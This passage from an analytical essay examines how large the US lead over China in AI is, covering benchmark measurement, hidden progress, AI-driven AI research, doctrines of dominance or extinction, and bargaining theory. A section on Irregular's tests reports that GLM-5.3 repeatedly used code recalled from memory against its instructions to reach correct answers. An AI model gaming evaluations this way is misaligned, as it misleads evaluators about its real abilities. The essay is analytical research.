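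One likely cause is that models have seen some of the answers. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in publicly available code. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the model used code it had reconstructed from memory in about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined, though in some of them the code only supported what the model had already found. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so memory inflates scores on both sides, and its effect on the gap depends on which side benefits more.

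### Months, points and percentages

Even when people agree on the scores, they can state the lead in more than one way. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures how long before each open model's release a closed model first reached the same score. On Artificial Analysis's index, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, 3.4 months after a closed model first did. By June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 60. The lead could also be stated as the time an open model would take to reach 60, which may be more or less than 3.4 months.

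The same difficulty appears in Epoch AI's May estimate, which put the gap at four months or 8 points. Epoch compared the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Both the four-month figure and the comparison can be right because scores rose unevenly. GPT-5.1 did no better in November 2025 than GPT-5 had in August, but GPT-5.5 Pro scored more than nine points higher five months later. Converting the 8 points to months at OpenAI's average pace between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 would give a lag twice as long as Epoch's.

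Percentages are even harder to interpret. The 3 percent that Bloomberg Intelligence reported came from LiveBench scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. In November, according to Tom's Hardware, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best American model scored 65, a difference of 28 percent. New American models explain part of the change, but Artificial Analysis had also added tests on which Chinese models do worse. A negotiator who saw only these two percentages could conclude that the American lead had grown ninefold in two months.

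### Test conditions and copied outputs

The way a tester runs a model can matter as much as the questions. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics and found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower without it. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best results from open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. *How far behind are open models* adds that testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may serve degraded versions and so exaggerate the gap. CAISI avoided this by running the models on its own servers. It also tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, so its results describe what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

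The software around a model also affects its score. On one public software-engineering test, CAISI's scores tend to be lower than other testers' scores, probably because of differences in instructions, supporting software and the amount of text a model may process. Suppose a model solves 60 percent of a set of puzzles with the software a tester uses for every model, and 90 percent with software its developer built for it. The lower figure would be better for comparing companies, while the higher one would be closer to what the developer can achieve with its own tools. Two governments could each cite the figure that suited them, and both figures would be accurate.

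Some Chinese progress may also depend on American models through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities its developers extracted this way, and said they used fraudulent accounts. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their gains come from distillation.

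If the committee is right, the same test scores support two opinions about the lead. China's released models might be six months behind, while its ability to advance without American models is much further behind. In that case, the gap would widen once American companies blocked the copying. Chip supply raises a similar question, since 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China. A Chinese official could answer that a model works equally well however its developer trained it, and that closing most of the gap with so little computing power is evidence of skill.

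Copying might also explain why the gap varies so much from task to task. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, did better than GLM-5.2 but fell far short of the best American models in UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The test included 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The best American models produced exploits that could run any code the attacker chose for 20 of them on average, and Kimi K3 did so for none. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raised distillation as a possible explanation. A developer can copy only the outputs it can obtain, and American companies restrict their most dangerous cyber capabilities. But the test does not establish that distillation caused the gap, because a company that had trained less on cyber tasks could get the same results.

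### What only the leader knows

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics manuscripts from a model that it had not released. Readers could check the proofs, but they could not run the model on anything else or find out how much computing the results took or how often the model had failed. OpenAI had all of this information. It also knew when the model had reached that level, which an outsider would need to know to express the lead in months.

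The actual gap between two AI companies equals the gap between their released models, plus the leader's unreleased progress, minus the laggard's. Suppose the released models are six months apart. If the leader's best internal system is three months ahead of its released model and the laggard's is one month ahead, the actual gap is eight months. If the leader is instead holding back one month of progress and the laggard three, the gap is four months. These figures are illustrative, because nobody outside the companies can estimate the real ones with confidence.

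Some groups also have more access to private information than others. Fasano and colleagues describe how Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders. But by July CAISI had tested the model with some safeguards disabled, so the American government can know things about American models that the Chinese government does not. The House Homeland Security Committee received classified briefings and attached a classified annex to its report, so Congress has presumably seen evidence about the gap that the public has not.

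*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, in which players act as governments and AI companies. The game's three facilitators warned that people with access only to public information probably have a limited or flawed picture of what is going on. This is a judgment based on experience, not a measurement, but it fits the case of a laggard that has to estimate the lead from product launches.

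### What the leader does not know

The leader also has trouble judging the laggard's unreleased work. Chinese companies publish many of their best models, which lets American testers examine them closely, but publication may come late. Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it strengthened the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that the company had since postponed other releases because it lacked chips. Outsiders would find it hard to tell a laboratory that is short of chips from one that is keeping a strong model secret. Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, which would deprive the American side of its best evidence about the gap.

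An undetected theft could make the leader overestimate its lead. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that stealing model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in the game *Intelligence Rising*, though how often players steal is weak evidence of how often states do. A leader that didn't know its latest weights had been copied would still believe it was many months ahead after losing most of that lead. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe a similar danger, that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems through secret cyberattacks. They add that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, so states are likely to disagree about its effect on the balance of power.

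The leader may not know the limits of its own systems either. Help Net Security reports that in another of Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly used code from memory to reach correct answers, although its instructions forbade this. Evaluators could count a run that reaches the right answer by breaking the rules as a success, a failure or no evidence. If a leader's new model gets the right answer in 60 of 100 runs but breaks the rules in 30 of those 60, its success rate is 60 percent if every right answer counts, 30 percent if the rule-breaking runs count as failures, and 43 percent if the company leaves them out. Access to the model's weights would not settle which figure is right. Two people inside the same company could therefore disagree about the model's strength by a factor of two, and an honest company could not simply give its rival the correct number.

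### How far apart informed parties could be

A well-informed person could hardly claim that China has caught up, given results like a Chinese model's 42 percent against an American model's 80 on a private software test. A lead of much more than a year would be equally hard to defend, since Chinese developers have repeatedly matched American models that were eight months old or less. An estimate of three months is defensible for someone who relies on broad public tests, and a Chinese official has some reason to prefer them to the private tests of an American government agency. Someone who relies on those private tests and expects the recent restrictions on chips and copying to work could defend an estimate of eight or nine months.

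Unreleased models widen the range of estimates further. A leader might start from nine months, add three for its own unreleased progress, and assume the laggard is hiding nothing, which would put the gap at 12 months. The laggard might start from three months, add one for the leader's hidden progress, and subtract two for its own, which would put the gap at two months. Each would be using accurate knowledge of itself and a reasonable guess about the other.

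Suppose the leader estimates its lead at 12 months, the laggard estimates it at 2, and both set m at 0.2. The leader then gives itself a 92 percent chance of winning, and the laggard gives itself 40 percent. A deal would be possible only if the two sides together stood to lose nearly a third of everything at stake by racing, even though they agree on what a month of lead is worth. The same uncertainty about the lead would make a deal easier if the leader worried about a hidden Chinese programme and OpenAI's manuscripts impressed the laggard.

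## How fast does a lead grow, and when does it decide the outcome?

Two governments could agree on how many months ahead the leader is and still disagree about how much that lead matters. That depends on how fast AI improves and on how much control the leader gains from having the best AI.

If capability doubles every four months, a leader who is six months ahead has systems 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times as capable as the laggard's. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes them 2^6, or 64, times as capable. The table repeats the calculation for other leads and rates of progress.

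| Lead | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |
| 9 months | 2.2 | 4.8 | 23 | 512 |

Faster progress also magnifies disagreements about how long the lead is. Suppose the leader thinks it is nine months ahead and the laggard thinks the lead is three months. Their estimates of the leader's capability advantage differ by a factor of 2.8 if capability doubles every four months, and by a factor of 64 if it doubles every month.

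These ratios allow decisiveness (m) to be split into two parts. Let τ be the doubling time in months, and let s be the strength of conversion, which is how strongly an advantage in capability raises the leader's odds of prevailing. If the odds equal the capability ratio raised to the power s, then

m = s × ln 2 / τ

This rule is only an illustration, but the two sides can easily end up with different values of m. Suppose they agree that the gap is six months, but the leader expects capability to double every month and the laggard expects it to double every four months. The leader then expects a 64-fold advantage, and the laggard expects the leader to have a 2.8-fold advantage. With s at 1, the leader puts its own chance of prevailing at 98 percent, while the laggard puts the leader's chance at 74 percent and its own at 26 percent. Their estimates of their own chances add up to about 1.25.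 If s is 0, the lead has no effect on who prevails, however fast it grows.

### How better AI speeds up research

The doubling time could shrink because AI has started to do AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model this as a loop in which better algorithms get more capability out of the same computing power, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. They ask whether this loop could keep speeding up progress if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. Automating all the research would not guarantee it, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

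In their model, progress in algorithms accelerates by itself if the product of three factors is greater than one:

- the return to research, or how much algorithms improve in the long run when research effort rises by 1 percent
- how much research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1 percent
- how much capability rises when algorithms improve by 1 percent

They set the first factor at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, on a scale that makes the third factor about 6.5. The second factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must make AI research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by 15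 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain is 9 percent per index point, compounded. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The estimate spreads that gain over the 16 points the index rose between the first model released with Anthropic's coding agent and Opus 4.8. The researchers conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

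Weaker feedback still helps the leader. With these values, the product of the three factors is about 0.56. If the leader permanently raises its research effort by 1 percent, its algorithms eventually improve by 1 percent. The resulting AI adds 0.56 percent to the leader's research effort, which improves the algorithms by a further 0.56 percent, then 0.31 percent, and so on. The improvements total about 2.3 percent, so the loop more than doubles what the leader gains from its extra effort. If the product were one or more, the total would grow without limit.

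If a laggard has the same resources as the leader and follows its path exactly, six months behind, the gap stays at six months. But if progress is accelerating, the leader's advantage in capability keeps growing, and it could rise from 2.8-fold to 64-fold. If progress is slowing down, the advantage shrinks.

The lead in months grows when the leader has resources that the laggard lacks. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to better models. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this feedback loop already exists within AI companies. The loop could speed up a company's progress even if AI had little effect on the wider economy.

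*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts a much larger acceleration. The computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year. Better training algorithms added a factor of about three, and improvements made after the initial training added roughly another three. Together, these amounted to an increase of more than 30-fold a year, or about 5.5-fold in six months. Human research effort, by contrast, grows by less than 5 percent a year. Once AI did as much research as people do, total research effort would therefore start to grow far faster than it ever has. The predicted result is a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

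That argument is mostly about how much research gets done, and it is less certain how much progress the research would bring. Cunningham and colleagues point out that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. The same could happen in AI research, but AI could also supply the extra effort more cheaply than any earlier technology did.

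### What lets a laggard catch up

A laggard does not have to repeat all of the leader's research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. A laggard that learned from publications or former employees which experiments had worked could skip many of the failures. Distillation would save it further work.

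Theft becomes more valuable as AI takes over research, because the thief can use a stolen model to do research. The thief would still need chips to run it, but export controls have not kept all American chips out of China. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, through 2025. That would be roughly a third of China's total computing power. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

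A shortage of computing power could also slow the leader. Automated researchers need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. If extra researchers can't make up for missing experiments, a company with a million AI researchers might still have to wait for its data centres. One study that Cunningham and colleagues discuss tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power for experiments, but its results were inconclusive. A model of a software-driven explosion therefore depends heavily on a poorly measured number.

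Better algorithms may also help only with bigger training runs. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues consider a formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect until the company obtains more computing power.

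This limit would slow the leader down, but it could leave a laggard with fewer chips further behind. If both sides had algorithms good enough to reach the limit, capability would equal the square of computing power (T²). A laggard with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power, roughly 80,000 Hours' estimate for China, would then have 1/256 of the leader's capability. The real relationship is probably less extreme, but a bottleneck in computing power does not necessarily help a laggard catch up.

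Diminishing returns help the laggard more directly. Suppose training has two equally expensive steps and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that step free, the total cost would only halve. Some methods are also close to a natural ceiling. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until it reaches the parts of research that AI can't yet improve. A laggard that goes through the same spurt later could close much of the gap.

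Recent test results do not show any developer gaining a permanent lead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports scores from a site where people vote on which model gives better answers. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and Alibaba's had 1,449. The scores are based on a chess rating system, under which this gap means voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 58 percent of the time. But the best closed model's lead over the best open one had grown to 3.3 percent, from 0.5 percent in August 2024. These votes may not reflect differences that matter for research or war.

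### What the evidence on compounding shows

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much AI contributes to its own development. Its index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* gives the starting point as 1 percent in March. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates with people, and none was at AL5.

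Other statements from the company are more cautious. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that the model was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers and had not crossed the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says AI is already speeding up the company's work, but that a system able to design its own successor without human help does not yet exist and is not inevitable.

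There is no contradiction here, because the share of work that AI leads is different from how fast the company works overall. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, Anthropic would finish only 1.35 times as fast. If Claude did 90 percent instantly, Anthropic would finish ten times as fast. As AI does more of the work, the slowest remaining human task matters more. According to The Decoder, reviewing AI-written code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

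The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues is also less certain than the gap between 9 and 15 percent might suggest. They assume that algorithms improve threefold a year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold for the whole process of building a model. With the tenfold figure and the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be about 2.1 instead of 1. The threshold would then fall to about 7 percent a point, and the feedback would already be self-sustaining.

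But the 9 percent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's engineers is very likely an overestimate. In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold. A twofold gain spread over the same 16 points is about 4 percent a point, which is below either threshold. Labour is also only one input to research, so research as a whole speeds up by less than the engineers do. The available evidence favours Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion, but careful analysts could still disagree if they chose different published figures.

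The speed at which models improve may not show whether gains are compounding. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one for an epidemic. The number compares how strongly AI progress feeds back into research with how quickly further progress gets harder, and gains compound when it exceeds one. In this model, compounding can begin before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be fast without compounding.

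A sudden jump in test scores, like Claude Mythos Preview's, is hard to interpret from the scores alone because it could be a temporary burst of progress or the start of an acceleration. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog analysis of the model, attributes much of its improvement to larger or better initial training. If that is right, progress may slow again once the growth in computing power returns to its usual trend.

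An American official who expects the lead to compound can cite the rise in Anthropic's index and OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research computing used by its internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. A Chinese official can reply that both figures come from companies that sell AI, and that they show how much the companies use AI in research, not how much faster the research goes. Even complete records of the past six months might not resolve the dispute, because it is about the future. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) how likely it was that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20 percent among the experts and 8 percent among the superforecasters.

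### When better AI becomes control over others

Even a rapidly growing lead in AI research may not give the leader much power. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that are enough to sustain the feedback loop in AI research from the broad ones that affect the economy. AI might improve rapidly at programming and mathematics, where a computer can quickly check the results, and much more slowly at messier work. A leader could then be 64 times better at optimising algorithms but nowhere near 64 times better at building submarines.

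Those who think a short lead could decide the outcome expect AI to overcome this limit. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning behind such claims. The leader would first automate AI research, which would turn its small lead into one that nobody could close. It would then use its AI to develop weapons and defences, such as cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate, huge swarms of drones and far better missile defence. Aschenbrenner suggests that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

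In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang likewise compared a country that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs. They agree with Aschenbrenner that such a lead would be decisive, but he wants the United States to win it, whereas they would deliberately preserve a balance of AI capabilities between countries.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) says that to have a decisive strategic advantage, the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from nuclear retaliation below an unacceptably disastrous level. Citing Coates, Winter-Levy and Lalwani, and Mitre and colleagues, it adds that this would require many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. Coates concludes that even the only country with powerful AI would be unlikely to gain such an advantage.

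A calculation with invented numbers shows how demanding the conditions are. Suppose the laggard has 300 warheads, the leader's first strike has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, and its defences have a 95 percent chance of stopping each survivor. If these outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one warhead gets through is still about 53 percent. Raising both figures to 99 percent cuts it to about 3 percent. The leader could never fully test such a system in advance, and a single hidden flaw might make many interceptors fail together.

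The two camps therefore disagree first about whether AI could make a disarming strike that reliable. They also set different standards for success, since a government that would accept the loss of one city needs a less reliable system than one that would accept none. However, a leader might dominate world markets, or cripple a rival's AI programme through cyberattacks, without disarming the rival. The threat of nuclear retaliation is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a lead could bring total domination, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could bring a large and lasting advantage.

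They also disagree about how long deployment would take. Suppose AI designs a new missile defence and the leader needs two years to build it. A laggard six months behind would have its own design 18 months before the leader's system was ready, leaving it time to add warheads or prepare other countermeasures. The leader would then have the only working system for about six months. If robot factories could build the system in two months, the leader would have its defence before the laggard even had a design. A lead of a few months is more likely to be decisive if the leader can build what its AI designs within that time.

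Civilian evidence suggests that deployment is slow. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. They also report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts slower progress wherever research needs expensive or lengthy experiments, which would include much weapons testing. A government that feared defeat might move faster than a typical company, but it would still have to build and test physical equipment.

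The advantage must also last. Patell and Guest point out that a laggard might expect to catch up in AI eventually, or to gain some other strategic advantage. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic pitch deck claiming that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. In May 2026 Meta was only about two months behind, so the developers of the best models did not yet have such a lead. But the prediction was about later generations of models, which have barely begun to appear.

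Companies hold most of the American lead, but only a government could use it for military domination. A rival may not distinguish much between the two. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A laggard that overestimates how readily Washington could use a company's models will also overestimate the leader's chances of domination, and so be more willing to accept a deal.

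### Three doctrines about where AI leads

Amadori and colleagues group these beliefs into three doctrines, based on public statements by researchers, executives and officials. Each doctrine implies something different about a handoff.

The dominance doctrine holds that the first actor to build superintelligence will be able to control it and will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. On this view, both compounding and conversion are strong. A leader that believes this has little reason to give up control, unless it sees a serious danger in racing or doubts that it will finish first. A laggard that shares this belief may be desperate for a deal, or may consider attacking before the lead becomes decisive.

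According to the extinction doctrine, progress will be just as fast, but nobody will be able to control the result. It then hardly matters who finishes first, because superintelligence would probably destroy or permanently disempower humanity whoever built it. This belief makes a deal much easier. In the earlier condition for a deal, (1 − d)(a + b) ≤ 1, d is the shared risk of disaster that a deal would remove, and a and b are the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning. Because a + b can't exceed 2, optimism about winning can't rule out every deal if both sides put d at 50 percent or higher.

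Supporters of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the existing economic and political order. Some expect great prosperity, while others fear mass unemployment or manipulation. Neither group thinks one country will use AI to subdue the rest. They may regard a race as ordinary competition that does too little harm to justify giving up control.

The hardest disagreements may arise when the two sides hold different doctrines. Suppose both accept a six-month gap and set s at 1. A leader that leans towards the dominance doctrine expects capability to double every month and gives itself a 98 percent chance of winning. A laggard that leans towards the replacement doctrine expects capability to double once a year and gives itself a 41 percent chance. If the only drawback of racing is the risk of a disaster that harms both sides, each would have to put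 that risk at about 29 percent before any deal became possible. The laggard in particular is unlikely to do so, because adherents of the replacement doctrine consider such a disaster far-fetched.

One person's views can fit more than one of the three doctrines. Amadori and colleagues find that Aschenbrenner, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Yann LeCun fit the dominance, extinction and replacement doctrines fairly well, respectively. But they quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in connection with all three. He has written that a temporary lead might become a durable advantage, and has put the chance of a catastrophe for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. He has also described a future in which AI transforms medicine and work while keeping much of the present order. A negotiator might hear any of these views from the same person, depending on the subject.

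The doctrines also don't show how common each view is among the people who would negotiate. Amadori and colleagues collected statements instead of conducting a survey, and they favour urgent international limits on AI. The statements are better evidence that influential people start from incompatible assumptions. Amadori and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who asked whether mutually assured destruction would have worked if decision-makers had held vastly different ideas of how destructive nuclear weapons were. Nuclear tests gave both superpowers direct evidence of how destructive the weapons were, but nobody can safely test whether superintelligence would bring dominance or extinction.

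Amadori and colleagues worry that the answer may become clear only when it is too late to act on it. Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States wait until it is clear that America will win decisively, and then offer China a deal. The United States would promise China non-interference and a share of the benefits, and China would accept limits on the technology. By then, the two sides would presumably agree about the odds, but China would face the commitment problem.

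## Why can the two sides not settle the question by talking?

If the leader told the laggard how strong it was, the laggard would ignore the claim. An example with invented numbers shows why.

### An offer that a strong leader refuses

Suppose the leader is either strong, with a 0.9 chance of winning the race, or weak, with a 0.5 chance. The leader knows which it is, but the laggard considers both equally likely. Winning is worth 1, and racing lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. The laggard makes one offer, and if the leader turns it down, they race. A strong leader expects 0.8 from racing and a weak one expects 0.4, so neither type will accept less.

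| Share offered to the leader | Laggard's result if the leader is strong | Laggard's result if the leader is weak | Laggard's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 (leader accepts) | 0.2 (leader accepts) | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0 (leader refuses and they race) | 0.6 (leader accepts) | 0.3 |

The laggard does better on average by offering the leader a share of 0.4. If the leader turns out to be strong, the two sides race, even though both would have done at least as well had the leader received a share of 0.8 or more.

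The political scientists Slantchev and Tarar give the rule for a bargain of this kind in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011). The laggard makes the generous offer only if it thinks the probability that the leader is strong is above a threshold. That threshold is the difference between the two chances of winning, divided by the sum of that difference and the joint cost of racing. Here it is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or two-thirds, and the laggard thinks the probability is only a half, so it does not make that offer. If racing cost each side 0.25, the threshold would fall to 0.44 and the laggard would make the generous offer.

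If the leader can speak before the laggard makes its offer, a strong leader would say that it is strong. But a weak leader would say the same, because it would get 0.8 instead of 0.4 if the laggard believed it. The laggard therefore learns nothing from the claim and still offers 0.4. Fearon proves a general version of this for announcements that don't themselves change either side's payoff. If some announcement led to a better offer, every kind of leader would make it.

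He allows an exception for parties that deal with each other often enough to build a reputation, since a party caught lying would suffer for it in later dealings. Concern for reputation might restrain a company that publishes test results every few months, but it would have less effect on a government that expected the current race to be the last one that mattered.

Strong leaders may also have little reason to prove their strength. In the example, a strong leader gets 0.8 from racing, and a laggard convinced of that strength would offer at most 0.8, keeping everything the two sides saved by not racing. The leader would gain from proof only if it could expect part of that saving, for instance because the laggard was willing to settle at 0.9.

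### Would another way of bargaining help?

Real negotiators can make many offers, call in a mediator or let an arbitrator propose the terms. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Fey and Ramsay study all such procedures at once, assuming only that either side can reject any settlement and fight instead. They rely on the revelation principle, a result from economics. Under this principle, any outcome that a negotiation can produce can also be produced by a simple procedure in which each side reports its strength and has no reason to lie. So if no procedure of this kind can guarantee peace, no negotiation can.

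Their argument, applied to AI, is that a procedure that always prevents a race must give strong and weak leaders the same share on average. If strong leaders got more, weak leaders would act like strong ones, because no risk of a race would deter them. The shared average must satisfy the strongest possible leader, and the remainder must satisfy the strongest possible laggard. This gives the earlier condition, a + b − 1 ≤ c1 + c2, where a and b are now the chances that these two parties give themselves.

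In the example, a strong leader needs 0.8. The laggard gives itself a 0.3 chance of winning on average, so it needs 0.2 after subtracting its losses from racing. These demands add up to exactly 1, so both sides would accept an arbitrator's proposal of 0.8 for the leader and 0.2 for the laggard. But the laggard would rather make its own offer, because doing so is worth 0.3 to it.

If each side lost only 0.05 by racing, the demands would be 0.85 and 0.25. These add up to 1.1, so no procedure could guarantee a deal, even though some deal would be acceptable to both sides whichever kind of leader the laggard faced. A strong leader's share could be anywhere between 0.85 and 0.95, and a weak leader's anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55. Fey and Ramsay point out that a third party could solve the problem with a subsidy. Here it would have to be at least 0.1. For AI, allied governments might supply money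 or computing power, but a tenth of the whole stake would be a very large amount.

Secrecy about fears of a catastrophe does less harm. Suppose both sides agree that the leader has a 0.7 chance of winning, but neither knows how much the other fears a catastrophe. A fixed split of 0.7 to 0.3 then suits both, however great or small their fears, because each gets what it would expect from the race without risking a catastrophe. Other procedures can still fail, particularly those that reward a party for seeming unafraid. But the result suggests that negotiators should worry more about how decisive each side secretly thinks the lead is than about how much it fears a catastrophe.

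### Why a strong party may pretend to be weak

A leader may also understate its strength, as strong sides have done in several historical cases. The laggard therefore can't conclude that a leader with modest claims is weak, as it could if leaders only ever exaggerated.

Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff gave his side a 50% chance if it attacked at once, so the two estimates added up to far more than 100%. Fearon attributes much of the disagreement to information Japan kept secret. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much a decade of reform had improved its untested army. It repeatedly offered compromises in 1903, but the Tsar made no real concessions, even though he did not want a war either. Japan could not persuade the Russians by announcing that its army was good,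 because they had no reason to believe it. It also could not explain how it planned to win, because that would have made the plan less likely to work. Only the British, who had recently become Japan's allies, had a better idea of its strength.

Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, examines a case that is harder to explain, China's entry into the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950 China wanted to stop American forces from occupying North Korea. It moved more than 300,000 soldiers in secretly, though moving an army in openly might have stopped the Americans. Officers could shoot any man who broke cover when aircraft appeared. In late November the American command estimated that no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced over 440,000 United Nations troops. It launched an offensive, and the hidden army shattered it.

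Slantchev argues that China wanted the Americans to think it was strong while they were deciding whether to advance, but weak if they advanced anyway, because the Americans could have used aircraft to destroy an army they knew about. In his model, a strong party with these opposing incentives sometimes makes the modest demand that a weak party would make.

The numbers from the first example can illustrate his model, with the leader now making the demand. If the laggard rejects it, the laggard can launch a crash programme before the two sides race. Suppose the programme takes another 0.1 off the laggard's payoff, but cuts a strong leader's chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.7 and a weak leader's only from 0.5 to 0.45. The laggard will then launch it only if it puts the probability that the leader is strong above one-third.

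In the outcome that Slantchev considers most plausible, a weak leader demands about 0.73 and the laggard accepts. A strong leader demands 0.9 half the time and 0.73 the other half. The laggard rejects the higher demand about 56 percent of the time and then launches the crash programme. The strong leader expects the same payoff from both demands, because the higher one may leave it racing against an alarmed rival, which is worth only 0.6. Because a strong leader sometimes makes the lower demand, a laggard that receives it should still think there is a one-in-three chance that the leader is strong.

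The model implies that a strong leader would hide its strength less often when a crash programme would hurt it more. If the programme cut a strong leader's chance to 0.6, the leader would hide its strength only a quarter of the time. The laggard would have so much to gain from the programme that a slight suspicion would be enough to make it start one, and a strong leader could no longer hide its strength by demanding 0.73. Slantchev also describes cases in which the modest terms are so poor that a strong party makes the demand partly hoping that the other side will refuse and fight unprepared.

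New secrets can also appear while the parties are talking. If a laggard inspected everything the leader had in January, by March it would have to guess whether the leader had secretly begun another large training run. If the laggard was sure there was no new run, the leader could gain by starting one. But if it was sure there was one and made concessions as a result, the leader could get those concessions without paying for the run. The leader therefore does best by being unpredictable, so one full inspection would not end the uncertainty for long.

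Regulation gives AI developers another motive to appear weak. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a company that found a way to get much more capability out of a permitted training run would have good reason to keep quiet about it, because the coalition might respond by lowering the limit on computing.

### One statement, several audiences

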